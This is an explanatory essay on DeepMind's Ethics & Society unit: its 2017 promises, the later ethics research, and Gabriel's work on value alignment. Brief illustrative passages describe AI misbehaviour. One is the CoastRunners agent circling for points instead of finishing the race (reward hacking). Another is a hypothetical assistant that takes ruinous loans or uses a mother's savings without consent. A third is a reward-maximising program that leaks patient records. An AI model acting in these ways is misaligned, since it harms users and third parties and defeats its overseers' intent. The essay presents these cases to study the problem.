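# DeepMind Ethics &amp; Society: Its Record Against Its 2017 Promises and Its Influence on AI Ethics and Alignment

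## 2017: Why DeepMind founded the unit and what it promised

DeepMind Ethics & Society was a research unit inside DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind launched it on 3 October 2017 to study how AI affects society and to help the company's engineers act on ethical concerns. Verity Harding and Sean Legassick co-led it. The name fell out of use within a few years, but other teams in the company took up its subjects, and most of the well-known papers came from those teams.

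At the launch, Harding and Legassick made promises that anyone can compare with what followed. They also gave the unit a brief ranging from racial bias in court software to human control over future machines. Largely separate groups of researchers had been studying these subjects.

### DeepMind and its undisclosed ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could perform intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014. Journalist Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* puts the price at $600m, while VentureBeat's *Alphabet's DeepMind sets up ethics and society unit* puts it at about $500m. DeepMind became famous in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go.

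DeepMind agreed to be sold to Google on the condition that Google create an ethics board to oversee the safety of the technology, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics in *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* Suleyman pushed for the board harder than the other founders, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. Hassabis explained the idea by saying that DeepMind's programs were still playing Atari games but that "we are on the first rungs of the ladder", a remark 9to5Google quoted from MIT Technology Review.

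Hodson found that the board had a legal basis. A person familiar with the deal told him that DeepMind and Google had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, and that it gave the board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind built. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer his detailed questions about the agreement, and it had not published the board members' names.

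The date of the first meeting is uncertain. Silicon Republic, in *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), followed the Guardian in placing it in early 2016. But Mallaby describes a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, that must have been earlier. Musk and Reid Hoffman attended as guests and later backed the rival laboratory OpenAI, which launched in December 2015.

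On this evidence, the board may have had real power, but over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not exist. Suleyman told Wired UK in October 2017 that the board dealt with AGI, a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook, as Quartz reported in *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. The company's first public scandal, however, concerned an existing product, a phone app for hospital staff.

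### The ruling on NHS patient data

The app was Streams, which alerts doctors and nurses when a patient's test results suggest acute kidney injury. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust, which runs a London hospital, signed an agreement for DeepMind to process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind began using them to test the app's clinical safety that November, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*.

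The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, announced on 3 July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act, in part because it had not adequately told patients about the test. According to ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust then had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit.

The ICO rejected the argument that patients had given implied consent because the hospital was using their data for their own "direct care". According to Inside Privacy, the ICO reasoned that someone who had visited the emergency department would not expect an outside company to test an app on their records. The trust had also not shown that the test needed 1.6 million records. The ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* added that the trust carried out a privacy assessment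 only after DeepMind already had the data. An academic study publicised by the University of Cambridge was harsher, calling mistakes in the original agreement "inexcusable".

The ruling was against the hospital trust, although some newspapers reported that it was against DeepMind. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) pointed out that the company had acted as a "data processor" on the trust's instructions. They also accepted blame, writing that DeepMind had built tools that clinicians wanted without thinking of itself as accountable to patients and the public: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

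The unit launched three months later, but the dates only partly support reading it as a response to the ruling. According to AI Business, in *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017), the unit had been in development for 18 months, which puts its beginnings around April 2016, more than a year before the ruling. Public criticism may still have played a part, since New Scientist exposed the patient-data arrangement in 2016.

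### Two groups of researchers with different worries

AI ethics here means research on harms and injustices that AI systems cause or may soon cause. AI safety means research on keeping AI systems, especially highly capable future ones, from causing serious harm. The definitions overlap, but in 2017 researchers in the two fields had different founding examples and different ideas of what counted as evidence.

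The journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica investigated software that predicted which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, and their investigation was typical of work in AI ethics. Among people who did not reoffend, the software had marked Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Such a program can discriminate without data on race because, as Science Trends noted in *Google's DeepMind Launches AI Ethics Research Unit*, the schools or housing in a person's area can stand in for race. Researchers in this field could examine a system already in use and identify the people it harmed. The remedies they proposed often involved law and institutions as well as code.

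AI safety researchers worried mostly about machines that did not yet exist. In their best-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the planet's resources, without any intent to harm, because its goal sets no limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularized such arguments in his book *Superintelligence*, and Legg had called AI the "number 1 risk" of the century as early as 2011. The field was tiny. In August 2015 two of its main institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had budgets of about $1 million a year each, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Musk's $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute was about five times their combined annual budgets.

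People studying court software and people who feared human extinction were both studying machines that pursue a goal their makers specified badly. They could still disagree about priorities, since the first group could see the paperclip machine as a distraction from injustices already under way, and the second could see biased software as a lesser problem. Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act on the intentions or values it ought to follow. Deciding what it ought to follow raises questions familiar in AI ethics, such as who chooses the values and who is harmed by a mistake.

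Joining the fields would therefore require ethicists to help decide what a safe system should do, and safety researchers to apply their methods to harms that people suffer now. DeepMind already had a separate technical safety team when the unit opened, and a later company page, *We want AI to benefit the world*, still listed technical safety and Ethics & Society under separate headings.

### What Harding and Legassick announced

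Both leaders came from policy and technology consulting, not academic ethics. Harding had advised Nick Clegg when he was Britain's deputy prime minister and then led public policy for Google in Europe. Legassick was a technology consultant who had advised DeepMind on policy.

Legassick and Harding (2017) announced the unit in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, giving it a "dual aim" of helping technologists put ethics into practice and helping society "anticipate and direct the impact ...". They cited work by Angwin and by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had written on AI's broader effects on social systems. They also wrote that all AI applications should "remain under meaningful human control", wording similar to the language DeepMind used for its safety research.

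The six research areas had the same breadth. Tom's Hardware, in *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit*, and BrainStation, in *DeepMind's New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics*, between them described:

- privacy, transparency and fairness
- economic impact
- governance and accountability
- AI risk, including unintended consequences
- AI morality and values
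- the use of AI on other complex challenges

Under the heading of risk, the unit planned to ask what new dangers arise when AI systems interact with one another, and how people can stay in control of those systems. A safety researcher could have asked the same questions, whereas privacy, fairness and economic impact were more clearly AI ethics topics.

The unit's work was to follow five principles. Research should benefit society, and it should be rigorous and evidence-based, transparent and open, diverse and interdisciplinary, and collaborative and inclusive. Harding and Legassick said they had developed them with academics, civil society groups and the unit's Fellows, who were outside advisers.

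The unit had six unpaid Fellows. In *2017: DeepMind's year in review* (2017), the company listed five of them: Bostrom, the climate specialist Christiana Figueres, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, and James Manyika, who chaired the McKinsey Global Institute. Bostrom was one of the most prominent figures in AI safety, while most of the others were known for work on economics or climate.

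The unit opened with eight full-time staff. Vincent (2017) reported in *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* that DeepMind wanted about 25 within a year and that the unit would begin publishing in early 2018. Nine outside organisations had signed up as partners, including the AI Now Institute at New York University, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Institute for Public Policy Research think tank, and a policy institute at the University of Bath.

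### Seven promises to check

The announcement, the principles and the first press reports yield seven commitments.

1. Size: the unit would grow from eight full-time staff to about 25 by October 2018.
2. Open research: it would publish all its research openly, starting in early 2018, and open it to peer review.
3. Outside scrutiny: the Fellows would provide "oversight, critical feedback and guidance" on its research strategy and programme of work.
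4. Funding of others: it would pay for outside research through unrestricted grants, make no attempt to influence the results, and disclose the money.
5. Public participation: it would hold public discussions and give people outside the company a voice in its work.
6. Practical help to engineers: it would help the people who build AI put ethics into practice.
7. Meaningful human control: DeepMind's AI applications would stay under it and would serve socially beneficial purposes.

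Only the first two promises came with a number or a date. Outsiders can find records of grants and public events, though DeepMind named no sum or minimum. Help to engineers is harder to verify because most of it would happen in private meetings. The best public evidence would be a tool or procedure that a product team adopted, or a design that changed on the unit's advice.

The seventh promise is the loosest. Legassick and Harding presented human control as DeepMind's starting premise, and wrote that understanding what it means in practice would take research. Tom's Hardware pointed out why: nobody wants a person to approve every change of a traffic light, and a hospital that begins by checking each prescription an AI makes might, over 20 years, stop checking most of them. A fair test is whether the unit or its successors worked out what control requires in cases like these, and whether DeepMind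 then made its own systems meet those requirements.

### No power over products

Harding and Legassick did not say that the unit could stop a product, reject a contract or inspect DeepMind's work before release. The Verge Today (2017) reported that the unit's researchers would work in parallel with the product staff and have no role in what they built. Quartz saw "no indication" that the unit would examine DeepMind's own conduct. This fits poorly with the sixth promise, since engineers would be free to ignore any help the unit gave them. SiliconANGLE was more hopeful. In *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017), it expected the unit to write ethical guidelines for DeepMind and thought the unit could help steer the company away from misusing its technology.

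Some of the confusion arose because several bodies had similar names and purposes. Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet, and Mike Bracken, a former government digital chief, belonged to the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work, but Science Trends reported that they would review the unit's conclusions. The Partnership on AI was a separate non-profit that DeepMind and other large technology companies had founded to develop good practice across the industry.

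| Body | Members | Subject | Known powers in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Ethics & Society | DeepMind staff, with unpaid Fellows as advisers | AI's effects on society | Research, grants and advice |
| Ethics board | Undisclosed | AGI | Control of AGI technology by contract, according to Hodson's source |
| Independent Reviewers of DeepMind Health | Nine outside experts | DeepMind's work in health | Scrutiny and a public annual report |
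| Partnership on AI | Companies and non-profits | Good practice across the industry | Research and discussion |

The health reviewers were the closest thing to an outside check on a product DeepMind was selling. Nobody announced a similar panel for its other products.

### The charge of public relations

Critics questioned DeepMind's motives within days. Quartz wrote that large technology companies had spent the year "making a big show of commitment to ethics" while producing little of value, citing the Partnership on AI as an example. TechCentral.ie, in *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017), predicted that the announcement would partly repair the damage the NHS affair had done to DeepMind's image. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, as summarised by Silicon Republic, asked how a company could be impartial about the ethics of a technology it hoped to profit from. She also wanted DeepMind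 to name the members of its ethics board or explain why it would not.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics raised a more limited objection in *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, a comment published in the days after the launch. It expected the unit to become an important source of knowledge, but thought that a unit inside DeepMind, and so inside Google, would lack the independence needed to build public confidence. The Council looked to bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy to do that.

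Suleyman expected people to ask "Isn't this just in-housing", and told his interviewer that he shared the concern. The company answered it mainly with the principles. Peer review would let outside experts find faults in the research, unrestricted grants would keep DeepMind from dictating results, and disclosure would let readers take the source of the money into account. The Fellows were unpaid, so they had no fee to lose by criticising the unit.

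These are reasonable protections for the quality of individual studies. They do less to protect the choice of what to study, because DeepMind still employed the staff and decided whom to fund. Peer reviewers also see only the papers that a company lets its researchers submit. Hodson reported in 2019 that some DeepMind researchers complained of having to fight through layers of internal approval before submitting work to a journal or conference. None of the principles obliged the company to act on what the unit found, so even excellent research might not change DeepMind's products.

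## 2018 to 2021: What the unit delivered, how its name disappeared and where its people went

In 2018 the unit was most visible as a funder of other people's work. One early partner was the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which announced a joint lecture series with DeepMind on 4 October 2017, the day after the unit's launch (Royal Society, 2017). Papers by DeepMind's own ethics researchers came later and usually listed the company, not the unit, as their affiliation.

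### Lectures, a citizens' jury and grants

The lecture series, You and AI, ran from April to December 2018, and Hassabis gave the opening talk. According to the programme that the Royal Society (2018) published that June, the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork spoke on how to define fairness for algorithms. Kate Crawford, whose work Legassick and Harding had cited at the launch, spoke on biased data and inequality, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz spoke on jobs. The season closed with large events in Manchester and London where the public could question experts. These speakers were unlikely to flatter the industry, but attending a lecture gave the public very little influence over decisions.

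The public was more involved in a citizens' jury that the RSA (Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce), a separate charity, ran in 2018 with DeepMind's money as part of its Forum for Ethical AI. Few other projects have such a clear link to the unit. In this project's first report, *Artificial Intelligence*, Balaram, Greenham and Leonard thanked "DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme" and one employee, Brittany Smith.

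Before the jury met, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,074 British adults online for the RSA, on 16 and 17 April 2018. Only 32% knew that organisations used AI to make decisions. Fewer knew about automated decisions in the workplace (14%) or in criminal justice (9%). After hearing about such systems, 60% opposed using them in recruitment and criminal justice.

The jury considered one question: "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" These are computer systems, with or without AI, that make or inform decisions about people or businesses. According to the RSA's final report, *Democratising decisions about technology* (October 2019), a market research company recruited 29 people from across England and Wales, with a mix of ages, ethnicities and social backgrounds and a rough balance of positive, neutral and negative attitudes to technology. Between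 25 and 29 of them took part at each stage. They met over four days in May, June and October 2018, questioned 24 expert witnesses, and received £355 each for attending all the sessions.

DeepMind commissioned the jury but had no part in designing or running it. The RSA hired an outside facilitator and appointed an advisory board to help choose the witnesses. It also held two separate workshops on facial recognition with young men from ethnic minorities, because it expected a mixed jury to drown out their experiences. The RSA called the jury "representative" in its summary but conceded in its account of the methods that the jury was "not strictly representative" of the population.

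The jurors accepted automated systems on conditions. They wanted the software to make predictions and a trained person to make the decision, and they wanted that person to feel able to overrule the machine. They also asked for:

- training data that was unbiased, anonymous and no more extensive than the task required
- regular audits by an independent outside body
- a legal right to an explanation and an appeal
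- safeguards in proportion to the harm a wrong decision could do

The jurors' trust depended heavily on who was using the system. They broadly supported AI in the NHS, which they trusted and knew was short of resources, though they worried that insurers might obtain the data. They were much more suspicious of police use of facial recognition. In recruitment, they feared that a company whose staff were mostly white men would have software that favoured white men, but they were open to an automated system deciding their own pay rises if they knew its criteria.

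The RSA concluded that public engagement could "significantly" improve the survey figures. That is plausible, but a jury of fewer than 30 people cannot establish it. The RSA had also warned that a public dialogue could damage trust if nobody acted on the results. Asheem Singh, who led its work on technology, reported one follow-up, which was in the health service and not at DeepMind. It was a project with the health service's technology body, NHSX, on how the NHS buys AI.

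The unit had a more direct role in the Partnership on AI, the industry non-profit. Harding co-chaired its working group on fairness, transparency and accountability with the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten. The group had 70 members from companies, universities and civil society and aimed to produce a practical toolkit for AI developers, according to the Partnership's *"Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" Working Group launches in London*. DeepMind also gave the Partnership £250,000 for a research fellowship on diversity in AI, according to the non-profit's *Why We're Creating a Dedicated Research Fellowship to Advance Diversity and Inclusion*.

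The amount of that gift was public. On its *Safety and Ethics* page, DeepMind also reported unrestricted grants to "several universities", but it did not name the universities or give the amounts, so an outsider could not use that page to check whether DeepMind had kept its promise to disclose funding.

### Separating fair from unfair influence

In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), DeepMind research scientists Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac returned to the dispute ProPublica had started over court software and argued that both sides were using the wrong test.

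ProPublica objected to the software's false alarms, which affected 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23.5% of white ones. Equivant, the company that made the software, replied that a given risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Both were right. The recorded reoffending rate was 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, and when the rates differ like this, only a perfect predictor can meet both standards.

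Chiappa and Isaac pointed out that both standards compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so neither can reveal bias in the records themselves. Police concentrate their patrols in a small number of neighbourhoods, often poor and non-white, so people there are more likely to have an arrest on file. A program that predicted every recorded outcome would meet both standards and still reproduce any discrimination in the arrests.

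They proposed starting with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of how the data came about. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Researchers then trace every path of arrows from a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, to the outcome, and decide which paths are unfair.

Their main example is university admissions. Gender can affect admission directly, if a college treats equally qualified applicants to the same department differently. It can also act indirectly, if women apply more often to departments that reject more people. Invented numbers show how the method separates the two. Suppose a college admits anyone who scores at least 50, and works out the score like this:

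score = 70 + Q − 5A − 4D

Q is the number of points an applicant's qualifications earn above or below the average. A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. D is how hard the chosen department is to get into, and it averages 2 for men and 5 for women.

With average qualifications, the typical man scores 70 − 8 = 62 and the typical woman scores 70 − 5 − 20 = 45. Of the 17-point gap, 5 points come from the direct path. The other 12 come through choice of department, because the typical woman's department is 3 points harder and each point of difficulty lowers the score by 4.

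The 5 points are plainly unfair. Whether the 12 are unfair is a moral question that the data cannot settle. A college might reasonably say that it is not responsible for where people apply. But if schools and families discouraged women from applying elsewhere, the difference reflects a wider injustice, and if the college had cut places in the departments women prefer, the fault would be its own. The answer can change what happens to an individual, as it does for one of these two rejected women:

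| Actual score | Score without the direct effect | Score without either effect |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 52, admitted | 64, admitted |
| 40 | 45, rejected | 57, admitted |

The paper also undermines the common legal remedy of hiding the sensitive attribute from the software. Chiappa and Isaac imagine a music school whose examiners mark women down in the entrance test but not in the final one. A program that predicts final results from entrance scores alone will underrate women, even though it has no data on gender. Given each student's gender, the program could learn to add the lost marks back.

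The method depends on having the right diagram. Chiappa and Isaac acknowledged that they had not covered how to choose one or how to estimate the size of each effect, and they warned that both problems could lead to misuse. Two experts who disagree about why women choose certain departments will draw different arrows and get different answers. But using the method requires them to put their disagreement on paper, while a single fairness score would hide it. Chiappa and Isaac also thanked Tom Everitt, one of DeepMind's safety researchers, for discussions, which is a small sign of contact between the company's ethics and safety researchers.

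### "Decolonial AI"

Isaac's next paper, *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), argued that AI can continue what scholars call "coloniality", patterns of power that began under colonial rule. Shakir Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png was at the University of Oxford.

They identified five places to look for such patterns: automated decisions about people, the low-paid labelling of training data, the testing of unfinished software, national AI policies, and international development projects. Their most concrete example is of testing. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools in the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. It chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker. The paper uses the term "ethics dumping" for moving risky work to places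 with fewer safeguards.

Mohamed and colleagues proposed three tactics in response. Engineers should question the assumptions behind their technical work as they do it. Companies and rich countries should learn from the people their technology affects, and the paper cited the RSA's jury as one model for this. Developers should support communities that can shape or reject a system, such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation.

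The paper also made one of the clearest early arguments from inside DeepMind for joining AI ethics and AI safety. It criticised the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of AI guidelines, for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI without asking whose values the guidelines represented. It argued that when engineers try to align a system with human values, someone has to decide whose values those are, and it called for "social safety" to be discussed alongside technical safety.

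The paper was less useful as guidance. A product team could not easily turn "reverse tutelage" or a "politics of friendship" into a design requirement, and the paper acknowledged that its tactics were not a conclusive method. It compared technology companies to the "metropoles" of old empires, but none of its cases was a DeepMind product. A disclaimer said the opinions were the writers' own and not necessarily their employers'.

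### Ethicists in the AlphaFold review

The best public evidence of practical help to engineers concerns AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists had worked on the problem for 50 years. When DeepMind saw in 2020 that AlphaFold might solve it, the company had to decide how much to release and assess whether anyone could use the predictions to cause harm.

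*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind decided on the release. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security specialists and policy staff. For AlphaFold, DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

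The consultation changed the release in at least one way. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but outside experts persuaded the company to keep them and label them clearly, so that biologists could see which parts of a structure to trust. Advisers also argued for free access and pressed DeepMind to help researchers in underfunded fields such as neglected tropical diseases. The committee then endorsed open-source code, a free public database and partnerships with groups working on those diseases.

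The design changed in response to ethical advice, which is the kind of evidence the 2017 promise called for, but it is harder to credit the unit with the change. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues never mentioned DeepMind Ethics & Society, and they attributed the change on low-confidence predictions to outsiders. The ethics researchers' share has to be inferred from job notices. DeepMind's undated notice *Ethics Research Scientist* includes supporting the company's training and review processes and writing ethics case studies for internal use among the team's duties.

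AlphaFold was also an easy case in one respect, because the advisers concluded that it would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, and most of what they recommended would make the release more useful and more popular. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that reviewers regularly suggested work to "change or slow", but they described no project that the committee had stopped. It is unknown how the committee would have treated a profitable product with serious ethical problems.

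Internal review continued after the unit was gone. By September 2024, DeepMind had become Google DeepMind, and a Responsibility and Safety Council was judging its research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles, according to company slides (Google DeepMind, 2024). The council worked closely with an AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, that dealt with extreme risks from future systems.

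### How the name went out of use

The name seems to have fallen out of use between August 2019 and October 2021. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in a directory of public-interest technology, links to a copy of the unit's web page archived on 1 August 2019. Harding still had the title of co-lead when DeepMind released the podcast episode *AI for everyone*, whose web page must date from before October 2020 because it recommends an exhibition due to close that month. By October 2021 the company was recruiting under a different name, advertising for an *Ethics Research Intern* (2021) to join the "Ethics Research Team". The directory now marks the unit as "put to rest".

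Two undated documents complicate this account. In the job advertisement *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, DeepMind sought someone for an "Ethics & Society team" that advised projects across the company on their possible effects. In its biography of Harding, Jesus College, Cambridge, calls the unit she founded to study AI's real-world effects "Policy and Partnerships". DeepMind most likely divided the unit's work, moving researchers into an ethics research team and outside relations into policy and partnerships. The old name may have survived for a while among the people who advised projects.

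By November 2024 Google DeepMind had been hiring for another newly named team, the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART). A year later, a Responsible Development & Innovation team was responsible for advising projects on their wider effects, according to the job notice for an *Operational Ethics & Safety Manager*.

DeepMind appears never to have announced or explained the end of the unit, or said whether its staff ever reached 25. The change of name may have been part of a routine reorganisation. The company has published no record of what the Fellows criticised, whether their advice changed anything, or when their appointments ended. The Fellows were the only outsiders with a standing role in scrutinising the unit, so without that record the public cannot check whether DeepMind kept its promise of outside scrutiny.

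### The people, and who should get credit

Six people link the unit to DeepMind's later work on ethics. Each had joined the company by the date given below, and some probably arrived earlier.

| Person | At DeepMind by | Role in the unit's years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verity Harding | October 2017 | Co-lead of the unit | Headed Policy and Partnerships, then went on secondment to Cambridge |
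| Sean Legassick | October 2017 | Co-lead of the unit | Still at DeepMind in 2020 |
| Brittany Smith | 2018 | Worked with the RSA on the citizens' jury | Still at DeepMind in 2020 |
| William Isaac | July 2019 | Research scientist on fairness | Co-author of DeepMind's 2024 report on AI assistants |
| Iason Gabriel | July 2020 | Philosopher working on values and alignment | Lead author of the same report |
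| Laura Weidinger | July 2020 | Colleague of the *Decolonial AI* authors | Co-author of the same report |

Harding, one of the unit's leaders, went to Cambridge, where she studied how governments had handled earlier technologies, the subject of her 2024 book *AI Needs You*. In 2020, Mohamed and his co-authors thanked Legassick, Smith, Gabriel and Weidinger as colleagues, so all four overlapped at the company. Gabriel, Isaac and Weidinger stayed and wrote the papers for which DeepMind's ethics research is best known.

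Crediting the unit with everything the company later published on ethics would exaggerate its record. A fair account separates three kinds of work:

- Work under the unit's name, where a public document names the unit or one of its leaders acting for it. The citizens' jury and Harding's role at the Partnership on AI qualify. So does You and AI, which DeepMind listed on its website under the unit's heading.
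- Work in successor teams by people from the unit's years. Gabriel's papers on values and Weidinger's on the harms of language models belong here.
- Work by later recruits, who joined after the Ethics Research Team had taken over the subject. The unit can claim at most to have made room for them.

It is hard to tell whether the work of Gabriel, Isaac and Weidinger belongs to the unit or to its successors. All three were at DeepMind around the time the unit's name was disappearing, but their formal membership of it is less well documented than Harding's or Legassick's. The same doubt applies to the two early papers. Chiappa and Isaac published theirs while the unit still existed, and *Decolonial AI* appeared as its name was going out of use, but both papers list their DeepMind authors under the company alone.

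## 2020 to 2024: Whose values AI should follow and what harms language models can cause

Alignment researchers in 2020 mostly worked on making a machine do what one person wanted. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asked what the machine should do when that person wanted something harmful, and who should decide when people disagree. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divided the problem into a technical part, how to make a system reliably follow a set of values, and a normative part, which values to give it.

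Gabriel's paper, like DeepMind's other early ethics papers, names the company but no team. He thanked safety researchers at the company, including Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt, as well as Chiappa, Isaac and Legassick. He also thanked three of the unit's Fellows from outside the company, Bostrom, Coyle and Manyika. This is one of the few public signs that Fellows commented on DeepMind's research, although Gabriel did not say what they advised or whether they did so as Fellows.

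### Why the choice of values cannot wait

Gabriel began with what he called the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. He doubted it because the way engineers build a system can suit some moral theories better than others. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. This suits a theory such as utilitarianism, which also tells people to maximise one thing, happiness. Rights are a poor fit because they forbid certain acts however much good those acts would do.

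Suppose a hospital program earns 1 point for each patient it helps and loses 10 for each patient whose records it leaks. It will leak one patient's records whenever that helps at least 11 others. If the penalty is 1,000 points, it will still leak them when that helps at least 1,001. Researchers had ways of adding fixed limits, but Gabriel noted that engineers had to specify the limits fully in advance, and that programs tended to respect them only approximately.

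Other researchers hoped to avoid the choice by having machines learn values from human behaviour. Gabriel replied that somebody would still have to decide whose behaviour to use and whether to exclude plainly unethical people. What people do also doesn't prove what they ought to do. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that building a machine that is itself a moral agent wouldn't help either, because its values might still differ from ours.

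A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that it hardly matters whether designers choose human rights or total happiness if nobody can make a highly capable system follow any values.

Gabriel's argument answers part of this objection. If the training method limits which values a system can follow, engineers who postpone the moral question may discover too late that their system cannot respect rights. Postponing it is also a choice, since a company that trains a system on users' approval has already made approval the target. But Gabriel claimed only that such a limit "seems possible", and his examples came from reinforcement learning as it stood in 2020. His argument justifies working on the moral and technical questions at the same time, though it does not make the control problem easier. A follow-up, *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), calls obedience to instructions and intentions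 a possible "stepping stone" to alignment with values.

### One request, six targets

Gabriel distinguished six things an AI system could follow. An invented example shows how much they differ. A man who is behind on his rent tells an assistant with access to his accounts, "Find me £1,000 by Friday." He means to pay his landlord, but he usually spends his spare money on online betting, and would keep doing so even if he fully understood the odds. He does not know that he qualifies for a grant from his local council. The password to his mother's savings account is on his laptop.

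| Target | What the assistant follows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | His literal words | Takes the first loan that pays out by Friday, at any interest rate |
| Expressed intentions | What he means | Finds a loan he can repay and sends the money to his landlord |
| Revealed preferences | What his past behaviour suggests he prefers | Borrows the money and moves some of it to his betting account |
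| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and knew the facts | Applies for the grant and leaves him free to bet |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Applies for the grant, blocks the betting site and uses his mother's savings if the grant is late |
| Values | What it morally ought to do | Applies for the grant and leaves his mother's money alone unless she agrees |

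Gabriel found a fault in each of the first five. Following instructions literally fails even in games. A program trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions can be misinformed or cruel. Revealed preferences can reflect addiction, or injustice, since people who have always had little may learn not to expect more. People with better information can still want to harm others. Interests are a better guide, but stealing can be in a person's interest.

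He therefore favoured values, which can combine the other targets. For example, a system might follow a user's directions unless they would harm someone else, as in John Stuart Mill's harm principle. This still does not settle whether the assistant should block the betting site, because societies may disagree about whether the man's freedom or his protection matters more.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel defined the last target, values, too vaguely to be put into practice. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use when making choices, except those that are only means to something else. Researchers can then ask users about real choices and record the criteria behind them.

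### Three routes to fair principles

Gabriel looked for a fair way to choose principles for AI, because he did not think finding the true moral theory would solve the problem. Even if philosophers found it, they could not convince everyone, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on those who disagreed. He took three possible methods from political philosophy.

The first is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles, such as human rights, for different reasons. But the rights with the widest support are mostly bans on harming people, which do not specify what goals a system should pursue. Rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also considered a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. Supporters disagreed about what the principles meant,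 and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. He concluded that talk of a consensus might be premature.

His second route is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Gabriel expected people behind the veil to want safe AI and perhaps opportunities for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Under the strongest version of this principle, a system would not be aligned until it benefited the world's worst-off people.

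Social choice, the third route, combines individual opinions by a rule such as voting. The difficulty is an old one. Suppose three people rank what an assistant should put first:

- Ann: privacy, safety, honesty
- Ben: safety, honesty, privacy
- Cat: honesty, privacy, safety

Two of the three prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to honesty, and two prefer honesty to privacy, so whichever value is chosen, a majority would prefer another. Gabriel still saw a strong case for democratic methods, because people have a reason to accept rules they helped to choose.

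Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, later tried a version of this by asking about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot (Anthropic, 2023). They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the company used to write 75 principles. The voters broadly agreed on most statements, though they fell into two groups. The exercise showed that a company can collect such votes cheaply, but people in other countries had no say.

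### What people chose behind the veil

Gabriel helped test the second route at DeepMind. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with a total of 2,508 people. The team came from DeepMind, and one member was also at the University of Oxford.

Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies the participant believed they were people. Some fields had many more trees than others, and more trees meant a larger bonus. The participant chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which helped those with rich fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Participants behind the veil made this choice without knowing which field was theirs, unlike those in the control group.

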